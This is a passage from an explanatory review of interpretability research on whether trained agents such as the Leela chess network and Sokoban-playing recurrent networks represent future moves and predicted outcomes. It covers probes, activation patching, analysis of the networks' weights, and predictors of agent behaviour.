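Even a probe that passes these tests may have found a prediction that the agent doesn't use. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied language models completing rhyming couplets. In large models of three families, a probe at the end of the first line could identify the word that would end the second. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at that point with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of completions, but Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost never did, instead going back to the original rhyme word. Hanna and Ameisen found something similar when they probed models for the animal that would appear in the next sentence of a story. Some probes scored well, but patching in activations from another prompt produced that prompt's animal less than 10% of the time.

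An experimenter can remove a prediction or write in a different one. If the agent performs worse after the removal, it may have needed the prediction, but almost any damage would have a similar effect. Writing in a different prediction allows a more specific test. Suppose an agent loses reward for stuck boxes, so it pushes the box down when the floor below is open and takes the detour when the corner is closed. If the agent uses its prediction to choose between them, writing "the box will be stuck" into its activations on the open board should make it take the detour.

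A successful intervention can still mislead, because a patch can change more than the prediction. Activations from the closed board also encode its walls, so the agent may be reacting to a false present state. The altered activations may also affect the choice of move directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested for a similar direct effect in language models. Strengthening the internal features for "accountant" made "an" more likely, which could happen if those features directly raised the score for "an". When they held the rest of the network's features fixed to isolate this direct effect, it was much weaker than the full effect, most of which had therefore passed through later steps of the computation.

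Another problem is that strong interventions can push activations far outside their normal range. Jung and colleagues steered one model's stories towards or away from social events by adding a direction taken from their probe. The steering worked both ways only at 16 and 32 times the normal spread of activations along that direction, and it made the writing somewhat worse. They included a random direction of equal size as a control, because a large enough push in any direction may change behaviour. The same method did not control a second model as well, even though its next events were about as easy to decode.

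A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because the agent may store the prediction in several places or recompute it from the board after the experimenter has overwritten one copy. In the box world, a convincing intervention would change the decoded outcome without changing the decoded walls or position. It would make the agent take the detour on boards where a stuck box reduces reward, and would not affect its behavior on boards where a stuck box makes no difference to reward.

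## Does the Leela chess network represent its own future moves?

Jenner and colleagues used both probes and interventions on a network trained only to play chess well. Earlier work on chess networks had mostly decoded features of the current position. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes two such studies. One found concepts such as the bishop pair in the game-playing system AlphaZero, and the other found the current board in a network trained on written game records. Jenner and colleagues instead looked for moves the network had yet to make, and the later studies of look-ahead in chess build on their results.

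### A chess player without its search program

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search program. The search program plays out many continuations, using the network to choose which ones to try. Jenner and colleagues removed the search program and studied only the network's policy, which maps one position to a probability for every legal move in a single pass. Without search, a slightly smaller network of this kind has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

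Without the search program, the network can only look ahead within a single forward pass. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that the policy learns to reproduce how often the search program tried each move, so it learns to predict the result of a search. Looking ahead could help with that, but so could rules of thumb, such as favouring knight moves that attack two pieces at once.

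The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Transformers process input in units called tokens, and in Leela each of the 64 squares is a token. Each layer updates a list of 768 numbers for every square. Attention heads move information between squares. Each head has a weight for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, which sets how much one square receives from the other. At the end, the network scores a move using only the numbers for the squares the piece leaves and lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares involved in them, which gave them a place to look.

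### A knight sacrifice on g6

To find positions where rules of thumb fail, Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each puzzle has a single winning move and comes with a principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50%, while a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters gave each at most 10%. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

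In one of them, White moves a knight to g6 with check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the h7 pawn, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so this principal variation has three moves.

The rook's move works only after the earlier moves, because the black pawn on h7 initially shields the king from a rook on h4. A network that tracked only what each piece can currently attack would not find the mate. Leela picks the knight move even though it receives only the starting position.

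### Patching h4

Jenner and colleagues first used activation patching. They took the replacement activations from altered positions in which the winning move no longer works. In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, where a piece would block the rook's check. They patched one square at one layer at a time.

In the knight puzzle, patching h6 has the largest effect in early layers, because it is the only square where the two inputs differ. In late layers g6 matters most, because the network scores the knight's move there. In the layers between, h4 matters most, even though nothing will happen there until White's next turn.

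The same pattern holds on average across the puzzles. After layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues found that the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averages only 0.55, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands.

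The square where the opponent's reply lands has no comparable effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but one explanation they offer is that the network doesn't need to consider the opponent's best reply, since the first move looks no worse without it.

### Heads that link the two moves

If the network uses the rook's move to choose the knight's move, information has to get from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, and one of them, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), stood out. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention weight brings information from the third move's landing square to the first move's.

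They then set only this weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5. A drop of 1.5 takes a move from 50% probability to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together did much less damage.

Other heads seem to compute what a piece will do after it lands. Of the network's 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues identified 78 whose weights match how a knight, bishop or rook moves. In a rook head, for example, a square exchanges information mainly with squares a rook could reach from it. They blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that would land there. In the knight puzzle, this would mean stopping the rook heads from moving information out of h4. They left the link between h4 and d4 intact, so that the network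 could still represent the rook's move but not what the rook would attack afterwards.

This test used puzzles with more than three moves, where the third move still has consequences to work out. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

Of Jenner and colleagues' experiments, this one comes closest to finding a representation of a predicted outcome, because the attacks from h4 will exist only if Leela moves the rook there. But they caution that these heads probably perform many simpler functions too, and the experiment doesn't decode what information the heads carry.

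### The probe

The probe tests whether the network's activations identify the third move. It starts from *t*₁, the square where the first move lands, which Leela's own output supplies. It then gives each square *y* a probability of being *t*₃, the square where the third move lands:

Pr(*t*₃ = *y* | *t*₁) = softmax_*y* [ (*U h_y*) · (*V h_t*₁) ]

Here *h_y* is the list of 768 numbers for square *y*, and *h_t*₁ is the list for the first move's landing square. *U* and *V* are learned tables of weights that each compress such a list to 32 numbers. The probe combines the two short lists into a score for *y* just as a linear probe combines activations and weights. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. (The published formula also adds a constant to every score, which cancels out in this step.)

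In the knight puzzle, the probe compares g6 with every square on the board and is correct if h4 scores highest. Jenner and colleagues based this design on the attention head L12H12, which computes its attention weights in much the same way. A second probe of the same form then identifies the square the piece comes from.

On puzzles the probe had not seen in training, it identified the third move's landing square 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. Picking one of 64 squares at random would be right 1.6% of the time, so a probe can learn something about likely third moves even from an untrained network's encoding of the board. The probe is also fairly large, with about 49,000 weights, far more than the smallest Sokoban probes. But the gap between 15% and 92% has to come from what the network learned.

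### What the puzzles leave out

The 22,500 puzzles are 2.5% of the original set, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their selection also favours sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, as when the pawn takes the knight on g6, in 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set.

All the effects are weaker in the remaining 17%, where zeroing L12H12's key weight has even less effect than zeroing the other 4,095. The head may therefore be specialised for sacrifices.

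The selection also leaves out puzzles Leela fails to solve. Sandmann and colleagues reran the analyses on the same network with both solved and unsolved puzzles. Their probe reached 90% on solved puzzles, and up to 79% on puzzles where an intermediate layer favours the solution but Leela plays a different move. So the third move the probe finds can belong to a line Leela does not play.

They also measured how well the network plays when its move is taken from an earlier layer. Its rating rises only from 993 at layer 5 to 1082 at layer 10, then climbs to 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. L12H12 is in the layers where the rating climbs, which is consistent with the idea that information about later moves improves play, though many other heads in those layers could also contribute.

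The probe's target is also a move rather than a position. The rook's move to h4 is a planned action, whereas the predicted outcome would be the board with the king in checkmate. After that move, only five squares differ from the starting position (the knight's old square, g6, h7, d4 and h4), so a probe for the future board could get the other 59 right by copying the current board. Jenner and colleagues did not probe for the future board, and later work that followed theirs also probed for moves.

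The opponent's reply is closer to an outcome than Leela's own later moves are, because Leela does not choose it. If the network represents the pawn taking on g6, it represents a consequence of its own knight move. In most of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, however, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, so the reply's effect is hard to isolate.

### Five and seven moves ahead

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, separated these cases and extended the tests to longer puzzles. He used the same network, with Jenner and colleagues' puzzles for three- and five-move lines and a new set of about 2,200 puzzles for seven-move lines. A seven-move line has four moves by the solver and three by the opponent.

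Cruz sorted the puzzles by the squares their moves land on, numbered in order of appearance. The knight puzzle, whose moves land on g6, g6 and h4, is type 112, and a puzzle whose moves all land on different squares is type 123. As in the earlier study, the squares the pieces moved from mattered little.

In most types of five-move puzzle, patching the square where the fifth move lands affects the choice of the first move. The size of the effect depends on where the last three moves land:

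| Last three moves | What happens | Effect of patching the last landing square | Five-move example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the solver moves elsewhere | Strong | 11223 |
| A, B, C | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate | 11234 |
| A, C, C | The solver captures the piece the opponent just moved | Weak | 11233 |

The same ranking holds for the third move in three-move puzzles, and partly for the seventh move in seven-move puzzles. L12H12 also carries information directly from the fifth move's landing square to the first move's in types such as 11223. Cruz therefore suggests that the network has learned one mechanism that it can apply at different distances, rather than a separate rule for each. However, L12H12 doesn't behave as he expected in type 12334.

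The evidence that Leela represents a future move gets weaker the further ahead the move is. Patching the seventh move's landing square has a small effect, and a probe for that square does only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz reports that Leela considers moves up to the seventh, but his results suggest that this is about the furthest move for which there is any evidence. They don't show that Leela can reliably work through a seven-move line.

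The mechanism also varies a lot between positions. Patching L12H12 has its largest effect in type 112, where the opponent captures the piece that just moved. In types 122 and 123, no single head has a strong effect. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, matters more in longer lines that don't. Monitoring only L12H12 would therefore miss much of Leela's look-ahead.

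Cruz also probed for the opponent's moves in puzzles where all five moves land on different squares. The probes predicted both players' landing squares with high accuracy, although they were less accurate for the opponent's second reply than for the solver's move after it. This is evidence that Leela represents how the opponent will respond. However, the probe for the first reply also did notably well on a random network, and Jenner and colleagues' choice of puzzles had made that reply easy to guess. Patching the squares where the replies land had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle, so there is no comparable evidence that Leela uses this information.

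### Two lines at once

To find out whether Leela also represents alternatives to the principal variation, Cruz looked for positions where it gives two first moves a probability of at least 30% each, and every later move in both lines at least 70%. He excluded checkmates and required the first and third moves of the two lines to land on four different squares. Only 609 of more than four million Lichess puzzles met all these conditions.

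When Cruz patched the square where the third move of either of the two lines lands, the other line's first move often became more likely. The attention head L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line, but little between the lines. So Leela seems to represent later moves in a line it may never play, which is a counterfactual prediction of its own moves.

The experiment shows that B's first move depends on information stored where B's third move lands. It doesn't show that the network weighs one line against the other, because the rise in A could follow from that dependence alone. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100%, so lowering the score of B's first move raises the probability of A's. If each has a probability of 50% and the patch lowers B's score by 1, A's probability rises to 73% even though its score hasn't changed.

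The samples are also small, with between 36 and 111 puzzles for each of the four types Cruz shows, and the effects differ between types. Cruz also composed positions in which two different first moves both lead to checkmate, because he could find none on Lichess. In these, the two lines were not always separate, since L12H12 also linked the third move of one to the first move of the other, and Leela sometimes chose neither mate.

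### A newer Leela and other chess networks

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. They trained replacements for the network's layers instead of probes for chosen moves. The replacements split the computation into thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any square. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "an opponent's knight stands here". To see what a feature does, Lin and colleagues removed its contribution and measured how much the move probabilities and later features changed.

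They applied this to a puzzle with the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook mate on h4. While the network was choosing the knight's move, features for a rook attack were active on h4, and a feature in a late layer passed this information back to g6. The finding agrees with Jenner and colleagues' account and was made with a different method on a different network, but it comes from one example.

Lin and colleagues also compared how BT4 computes its two most likely moves. They took the 100 features that most influenced each move, and on average only 7% of the combined set influenced both. Removing a feature mainly changed other features that support the same move. When one move was the clear favourite, the average effect was 67.1% within a move's own set and 1.8% across the two sets. BT4 therefore seems to compute its candidate moves largely in parallel. Some of this separation follows from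 the network's design, since it scores each move from that move's own two squares.

Work on chess networks outside the Leela family has not yet examined future moves, so it leaves open whether those networks learn the kind of look-ahead found in Leela. *Chessformer* (2026) studied Maia-3, which like Leela treats each square as a token, and found features that activate on the squares involved in tactics such as forks and pins. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* mentions another study of Maia-3, which identified a head that suppresses aimless knight moves.

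### Is it search?

The evidence that Leela looks ahead is good in the selected puzzles. The network contains information about a later move, and interfering with that information changes its current choice in ways that interfering elsewhere does not. The evidence that it searches is weaker. Leela seems to represent more than one line of play, and it compares them in a minimal sense, since it picks whichever first move scores highest. But no one has demonstrated any comparison beyond this final one between scores.

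A search program also has to compare the opponent's replies, because a move is only as good as its result against the best reply. The existing experiments cannot show whether Leela does this, because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles with one obvious reply, and Cruz used only positions where Leela gave the reply a high probability in both lines.

BT4's mistakes also look unlike those of a search program. In one of Lin and colleagues' positions, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8% and another capture 35.8%. Removing a white pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, raises the queen move's probability to 91.7%. Such mistakes are rare, as BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, but a search that looked even one move ahead would never make them.

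BT4 also solves 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles. These lines take nine moves, two more than the distance at which Cruz's signal had almost disappeared in the older network. BT4 may look further ahead, or it may often recognise a promising first move without working out the rest.

Cruz says he cannot tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. L12H12 fits both because it responds to a recurring pattern in which a piece moves, the opponent captures it and the solver moves elsewhere. A network could learn that such sequences tend to win without itself working out each position along the way. Such a network would still be looking ahead if it used the later move to choose the present one, but it would not be comparing the results of different lines.

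A more direct test would use positions where the opponent has two good replies, each calling for a different third move. The first move is sound only if White has an answer to both. If Leela checks both replies, spoiling the information about either answer should make it less likely to play the first move. If it follows only the most obvious line, spoiling the information about White's answer to the other reply should make little difference.

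## How does the Sokoban network build its plan?

A probe can show that an agent's activations encode its later moves, but not how the network works those moves out. To find out how, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) studied the weights of an agent that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The agent is a DRC, a recurrent network trained from reward alone, without a search program or a built-in model of the game.

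The network's layout makes this kind of work easier. It has three layers of 32 channels each, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. The network runs each layer three times before every move. It carries its activations over to the next move, so it can continue a plan it has started.

### Path channels

A path channel marks future pushes in one direction. If the "right" channel has a high value on a square, the agent will push a box right once the box is on that square. A row of marked squares forms a path, and following it from a box shows where the box will go. Each mark is therefore a planned action, and the whole path describes a predicted outcome.

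Taufeeque and colleagues labelled 75 of the 96 channels, or 78%.

| Group | Channels | What the channels mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which the agent will push a box in one direction |
| Agent movement | 18 | Squares from which the agent itself will move in one direction |
| Combined plan | 29 | Mixtures of several directions |
| Entities | 8 | Mainly the targets |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

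They checked the labels by using linear regression to reconstruct each channel's values. When the regression used only the current contents of each square, its reconstructions of the box-movement channels had an average correlation of 0.21 with the true values. Adding the moves that the agent went on to make raised this to 0.66. For the entity channels, which mark the present state, the correlation rose only from 0.71 to 0.77, as expected. The first regression resembles a weak observation baseline, because the contents of a single square don't show where a path could lead.

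The network has separate channels for near and distant moves. This lets it represent two pushes from the same square, for example right in three moves' time and down in twenty, which a single mark per square could not do. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term channels roughly the 10th to the 50th. Of the 20 box-movement channels, 7 are long-term. The 50-move range fits an earlier result. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps in advance.

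In the example, the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel on that square, while a long-term "down" channel stores the later push down. After the agent pushes right, the new positions on the board cancel the "right" mark. This ends the suppression, and the "down" mark moves into the short-term "down" channel.

### Plan extension kernels

A convolution kernel is a small table of weights that the network applies in the same way at every square. The recurrent kernels here are 3 × 3, so in one pass a value can only spread to a neighbouring square. Plan extension kernels are the ones that lengthen a path. If *R*(*x*, *y*) is the value of the "right" channel in column *x* and row *y*, and *D*(*x*, *y*) the value of the "down" channel, an idealised version adds these contributions:

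- forward from a box: *a* · *R*(*x* − 1, *y*) to *R*(*x*, *y*)
- backward from a target: *a* · *R*(*x* + 1, *y*) to *R*(*x*, *y*)
- forward round a corner: *b* · *R*(*x* − 1, *y*) to *D*(*x*, *y*)

The first contribution accounts for a box pushed right from column *x* − 1 into column *x*, where the agent can push it right again. The second works back from a push to the push that would have to come before it. The third lets a box that arrives from the left continue downwards. The turning weight *b* is smaller than *a*, so paths tend to run straight until something stops them.

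Other kernels take the board image as input and produce the first activations near boxes and targets. They also add negative values at walls and other obstacles, which stop a path from extending through them. When two directions compete for the same square, the short-term channels inhibit each other, and the stronger one soon suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues printed each kernel that connects the "down" channels and note that most do not show the ideal pattern. The network also multiplies several such sums together in each update instead of just adding them.

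### A small board, pass by pass

On the board below, # is a wall, A holds a box and F is the target. The agent starts to the left of A.

```
# # # # # # #
# . . . . . #
# . A B C D #
# # # . . E #
# # # . . F #
# # # # # # #
```

The box can reach F with three pushes right, from A, B and C, then two pushes down, from D and E. In this example, a straight extension passes on a mark's full value and a turn passes on 0.4 of it. A path loses 2 if its next push would hit a wall. A square whose value falls below zero sends that value back along the path in the next pass. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, but the steps follow the published mechanism.

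| Pass | A, right | B, right | C, right | D, down | E, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |

The table shows only the two chains that will meet, one growing forward from the box and the other backward from the target. In pass 2, C receives 1 from B and 0.4 from the turn at D, and all five pushes now have marks. Two passes were enough because the path grew from both ends.

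In pass 3, the forward chain would continue straight through D, but "right" on D receives 1.4 from C and loses 2 to the wall. That leaves −0.6, so "down" has the higher value there. In pass 4, the −0.6 feeds back to C and lowers its value to 0.8, but the path remains.

Suppose that E is a wall. No chain comes up from the target through E, so C reaches only 1 in pass 2. In pass 3, "right" on D falls to 1 − 2 = −1, and in pass 4 this cancels the mark on C. "Down" on C, which "right" had been suppressing, can now take over. The new path runs down from C to the bottom row and then right to F. Taufeeque and colleagues call this backtracking, because the network drops the last part of a failed path and tries another branch.

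The network must also convert the box path into steps for the agent. Some kernels copy the path into the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand. These channels also extend paths from the agent to the box. A final set of eight channels extracts the next move and passes it to the output.

### Interfering with the plan

To test whether the labelled channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues disrupted the values stored in different groups of channels. The share of medium-difficulty levels the network solved fell by 57.6% when they disrupted 59 planning channels and by 10.5% when they disrupted the other 37 channels. The groups differ in size, but disrupting a random 37 of the planning channels still caused a 41.3% drop.

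A second experiment tested backtracking. On a 20 × 20 board, a path working back from the target ran into a wall, and the network abandoned it for a better one. When the experimenters forced the negative values at that wall to be positive, the network extended the path through the wall and failed to find the correct route. They repeated this at places in 512 levels where a path had weakened sharply next to a negative value. The intervention prevented the weakening in 85% of cases in the long-term channels but only 49% in the short-term ones. The experimenters suggest that negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as settling competition between directions.

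The experimenters tested that competition on a level with two equally good paths. Both paths were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within about two moves. After the experimenters removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both paths stayed active. So the network briefly represents a path it will not take, and selects between paths by comparing their strengths. This is search in a limited sense, and the evidence for it is stronger than any found in the chess network.

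Choosing between paths by strength is crude, though. In another Sokoban level, the experimenters inserted two unfinished paths into the network's activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path, but it chose the shorter one when the longer path had three squares left to fill instead of two. The shorter path usually connects first in normal play, so the network seems to prefer shorter paths.

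The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so six extra pushes reduce it by at least 0.6. The strength of a path therefore can't be the total future reward that the agent expects from it. In the *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* slides, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues more cautiously call it "sort of a value function". The path channels are a fairly clean case for separating predicted outcomes from predicted rewards, because they show where a box will go but their strengths don't reflect the step penalty.

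### What the mechanism adds to a probe

A probe may compute the answer itself, as when it added an agent's next move to the agent's position. In the Sokoban network, a kernel does the addition. It adds the effect of a push to the box's position by moving a mark one square to the right, using weights that were there before anyone trained a probe.

This settles the question for the path itself, but a probe that reported where a box will be after eight pushes would still have to follow eight marks, and the network may never compute that position separately. Like a probe's training data, the labels also depend on comparing activations with what the agent later did. They are more than a correlation because the weights explain how the marks arise, and because changing the marks changes the plan in the expected way.

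Knowing the mechanism also allowed Taufeeque and colleagues to repair some of the network's failures. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger boards its paths faded before they were complete. If the network was extending paths too weakly, stronger weights should help. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let it solve a zigzag level at sizes up to 25 × 25; before, it had failed above 15 × 15. A factor of 1.4 was too much on one 40 × 40 board, where the plan got stuck in a loop. A probe could have shown the path fading, but not which weights to change.

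### A model of pushing, or a rule for drawing paths?

Taufeeque and colleagues say that the kernels represent "part of a learned transition model", meaning a model of how actions change the board. Alternatively, the network may draw lines between boxes and targets using local rules that happen to work in this game. An earlier project at the research group FAR AI, *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, describes a network that solves mazes with a local rule, without needing to predict what would happen to someone walking through them. The network marks dead ends as negative and works back from them, junction by junction, until only the route remains. The rule succeeds because those mazes contain no loops.

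The two descriptions are equivalent for a single push across open floor. Wherever the box is on the board, it moves one square in the direction of the push, and a kernel that shifts a mark by one square fully describes that move.

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It defines a learned model as faithful if, for every state and action, predicting the next internal state gives the same result as taking the action and encoding the state that follows. The encoding must also preserve everything about the state. This definition is for agents with a separate prediction component, which the DRC lacks, so it applies here only by analogy.

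By that standard, path extension covers only part of what a push does. A push also moves the agent, clears the square the box was on, and may block another box's route. In the example, the agent must walk round the box before pushing it down from D. The signals known to stop a path come from walls, boxes and targets, and the turning kernels only switch a mark from one direction to another. The agent-movement channels search for a route to the box, but this doesn't show that the box's path disappears when no route exists.

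It is unclear whether the network represents a box in a corner as stuck. A path that leads into a dead end weakens and disappears, so the network can avoid the corner without storing anything that means "stuck". Taufeeque and colleagues say that negative values may also help prevent such traps, but they don't explain how. A missing path could mean that the box is stuck, that the agent can't reach it, or that the network hasn't found the route yet.

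The evidence suggests that the network has a partial model of where boxes go when the agent pushes them. To test whether it can predict more than this, researchers could use a board where one box blocks the only route for another. If the network predicts the board after the first box has moved, its planned path for the second box should cross the first box's square before the agent touches either box. If it just extends paths across the current board, that path should appear only after the first box has moved.

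Some of the network's choices remain unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns to the first, apparently to save steps, but the mechanism does not account for when it switches. Moving the agent's starting position by one square can also change which plan the network chooses, for no visible reason.

Taufeeque and colleagues reverse-engineered only one network, though they expect others of the same design to work similarly. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) offers some indirect support by comparing recurrent Sokoban agents with two and four layers. The two-layer agent's decoded plans were at first less complete than the four-layer agent's, but caught up over the next few moves. That fits a plan that grows as the network keeps running, but it doesn't show that those agents use the same kernels.

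## Are predictions easier to read in agents trained to predict?

Taufeeque and colleagues had to work out the Sokoban network's plan from its weights because training had rewarded the network only for solving levels, not for making predictions. Other agents are trained to predict. Some have a separate learned world model, which they use before each move. Others make predictions only during training, as an extra task.

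### Four agents and a blue square

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared four kinds of Sokoban agent. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly by trying out sequences of moves, called rollouts, in a learned world model. MuZero follows a fixed search procedure, while Thinker learns how to use its world model. DRC and IMPALA have no world model. DRC still behaves as if it plans, but IMPALA, a standard network, does not.

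For each agent, they trained a separate network, the predictor, to forecast the agent's next five actions. A forecast counted as correct only if all five were right. They also painted a random empty square blue, which didn't affect the game, and trained a predictor to forecast whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The baseline predictor received the board and the agent's current action, so it could already use the shortcut of predicting from position and move. They then added the agent's inner state to these inputs.

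| Agent | Inner state added | Forecast of five actions | Forecast of the blue square |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | The rollout its search visited most | Rose from 40% to 87% | Much better |
| Thinker | All rollouts and a summary of the search | Similar gain | Much better |
| DRC | Activations at every internal step | Moderate gain | No gain |
| IMPALA | Activations of the last convolutional layer | Moderate gain | No gain |

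If errors on the five actions were independent, MuZero's figures would correspond to about 83% and 97% per action. Even a perfect reading of its plan would sometimes mispredict its behaviour, because MuZero searches again before every move and may change the plan.

The moderate gains are harder to interpret. Chung and colleagues say the activations may contain plans, or may just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. IMPALA's gain suggests the second possibility explains at least some of the effect. The predictor was a large network, so these results don't show how much a linear probe could read.

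Like the box in the corner, the blue square doesn't affect the agent's reward. Chung and colleagues suggest that the DRC and IMPALA therefore ignore it. When the researchers also gave the predictor activations from IMPALA's earlier layers, its forecasts improved slightly, probably because those layers still encode the square. But the predictor's input always included the board with the square on it. If the activations had clearly revealed the agent's route, the predictor could have checked whether the route crossed the square. So either the route was hard to recover, or the predictor didn't learn to make that check from 50,000 examples.

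MuZero and Thinker represented the blue square because Chung and colleagues added a training penalty for any difference between the predicted board and the real one, including differences that don't affect reward. Without that penalty, a world model could work well for MuZero's search and still leave the square out. Designers can therefore make an outcome readable, but they have to include it in what the world model predicts.

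### Running the agent in a simulator

Chung and colleagues also tried forecasting without looking inside the agent. They trained world models alongside the DRC and IMPALA agents, which never used them, and ran each agent in its world model for five steps. Predictors given these simulated runs forecast both actions and events better than predictors given MuZero's or Thinker's plans. The world models were so accurate that the agents behaved in them almost exactly as they did in the real game.

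This may be the better method for someone who only wants a warning, but it does not reveal what the agent expects. If an agent pushes a box into a corner without foreseeing that the box will get stuck, an accurate simulation will still show the box stuck.

The advantage also depends on the simulator. Chung and colleagues made accurate modelling difficult in three ways:

- They shrank the world model, which then predicted that a box would pass through a wall and left out the blue square.
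- They cancelled a random 25% of the agent's actions. The world model could not represent chance, so the agent gradually faded from its predicted pictures.
- They displayed the agent up to one step from its true position, and it vanished from the predicted pictures.

Action forecasts from plans generally lost less accuracy than those from simulated runs. According to Chung and colleagues, this is because an agent can still make and follow a plan based on a poor model, whereas an agent in a poor simulator sees boards unlike any in its training and behaves differently. For the blue square, plans did better in some cases and simulation in others, since knowing the planned moves doesn't help much if the world model gets their result wrong. Chung and colleagues trained only one agent of each kind per condition, so small differences between the methods may not be reliable.

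These tests scored every forecast against what happened, so a probe that accurately read MuZero's predictions would be marked wrong wherever MuZero's model wrongly predicts that a box will pass through a wall.

### Facts about a room

A prediction objective might also make an agent's activations easier to read, even if the agent never plans with the predictions. *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale and colleagues, 2020) tested this with agents that explored a simulated room and earned reward for visiting each object. The agents saw only a first-person view, so they had to remember the rest of the room.

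One agent learned from reward alone. Two others also had a network that started from the agent's memory, received its later actions, and predicted what the agent would see. With SimCore, this network had to generate the future image, while with CPC|A it only had to distinguish the true future observation from observations in other episodes.

Das and colleagues then trained a decoder, without changing the agent, to answer questions such as "What is the color of the chair near the table?" from the agent's memory at the end of an episode. The decoder answered 60% of questions correctly for SimCore, 32% for CPC|A and 31% for the agent without a prediction objective. A decoder that received only the question reached 29%. On simple questions about an object's colour, SimCore scored 81% and the others scored 10% or less, no better than chance for ten colours.

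A larger decoder did not help with the agent trained on reward alone, which suggests that the agent's memory did not hold the answers in any form the decoder could learn to use. That agent still explored well, and the CPC|A agent explored even better, so a prediction objective can improve behaviour without making these facts readable. Das and colleagues don't establish why SimCore differs, but generating an image requires the colour and shape of every visible object, whereas picking out the right image may require only a few cues.

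The questions all concern the present room. The colour of a chair does not depend on what the agent does next, so the result shows that predicting images can make an agent's memory more readable, but it does not show the same for the agent's predicted outcomes. Das and colleagues could have asked what the agent would see after turning left, but did not.

### Displaying imagined states

Wichers and colleagues used a network's own output stage to draw its intermediate activations, and hoped to display an agent's predicted states in the same way. If an agent in a maze predicts the result of going left, its activations might store that state in the same format as the states it outputs. Researchers could then see the prediction without labeling counterfactual outcomes to train a probe.

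Their Game of Life experiment tested only part of this idea, because the game has no agent and no actions. But it offers some evidence that the intermediate states were steps in the computation. The fourth state was the network's only training target, yet on average the network learned to produce the second state about 5,500 training steps before the fourth, and the third about 2,800 steps before it.

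The method worked best when the network's structure matched the game's. The score fell from 0.99 to 0.74 when the network had two internal steps and the game had three, and to 0.40 when each internal step had its own weights.

Wichers and colleagues improved some of the weaker results by also training the output stage to produce pictures that a second network could not distinguish from real Game of Life states. This is safe when the experimenter can check the pictures against the true states, but risky when the agent's expectations are unknown, because an output stage trained to draw plausible states may draw one even if the agent has predicted nothing.

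The method also assumes that a network represents whole future states. The Leela network seems to store a future move on the squares involved, so there may be no complete future board to display. That could be one reason the method failed on chess.

### Language agents that predict the next observation

Language agents can state predictions in words. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a text world model as one that takes a state and a possible action and describes the resulting state, such as a web page or a command's output. Some models produce the whole next state and others only the change, which is much shorter when a click alters a few elements of a web page.

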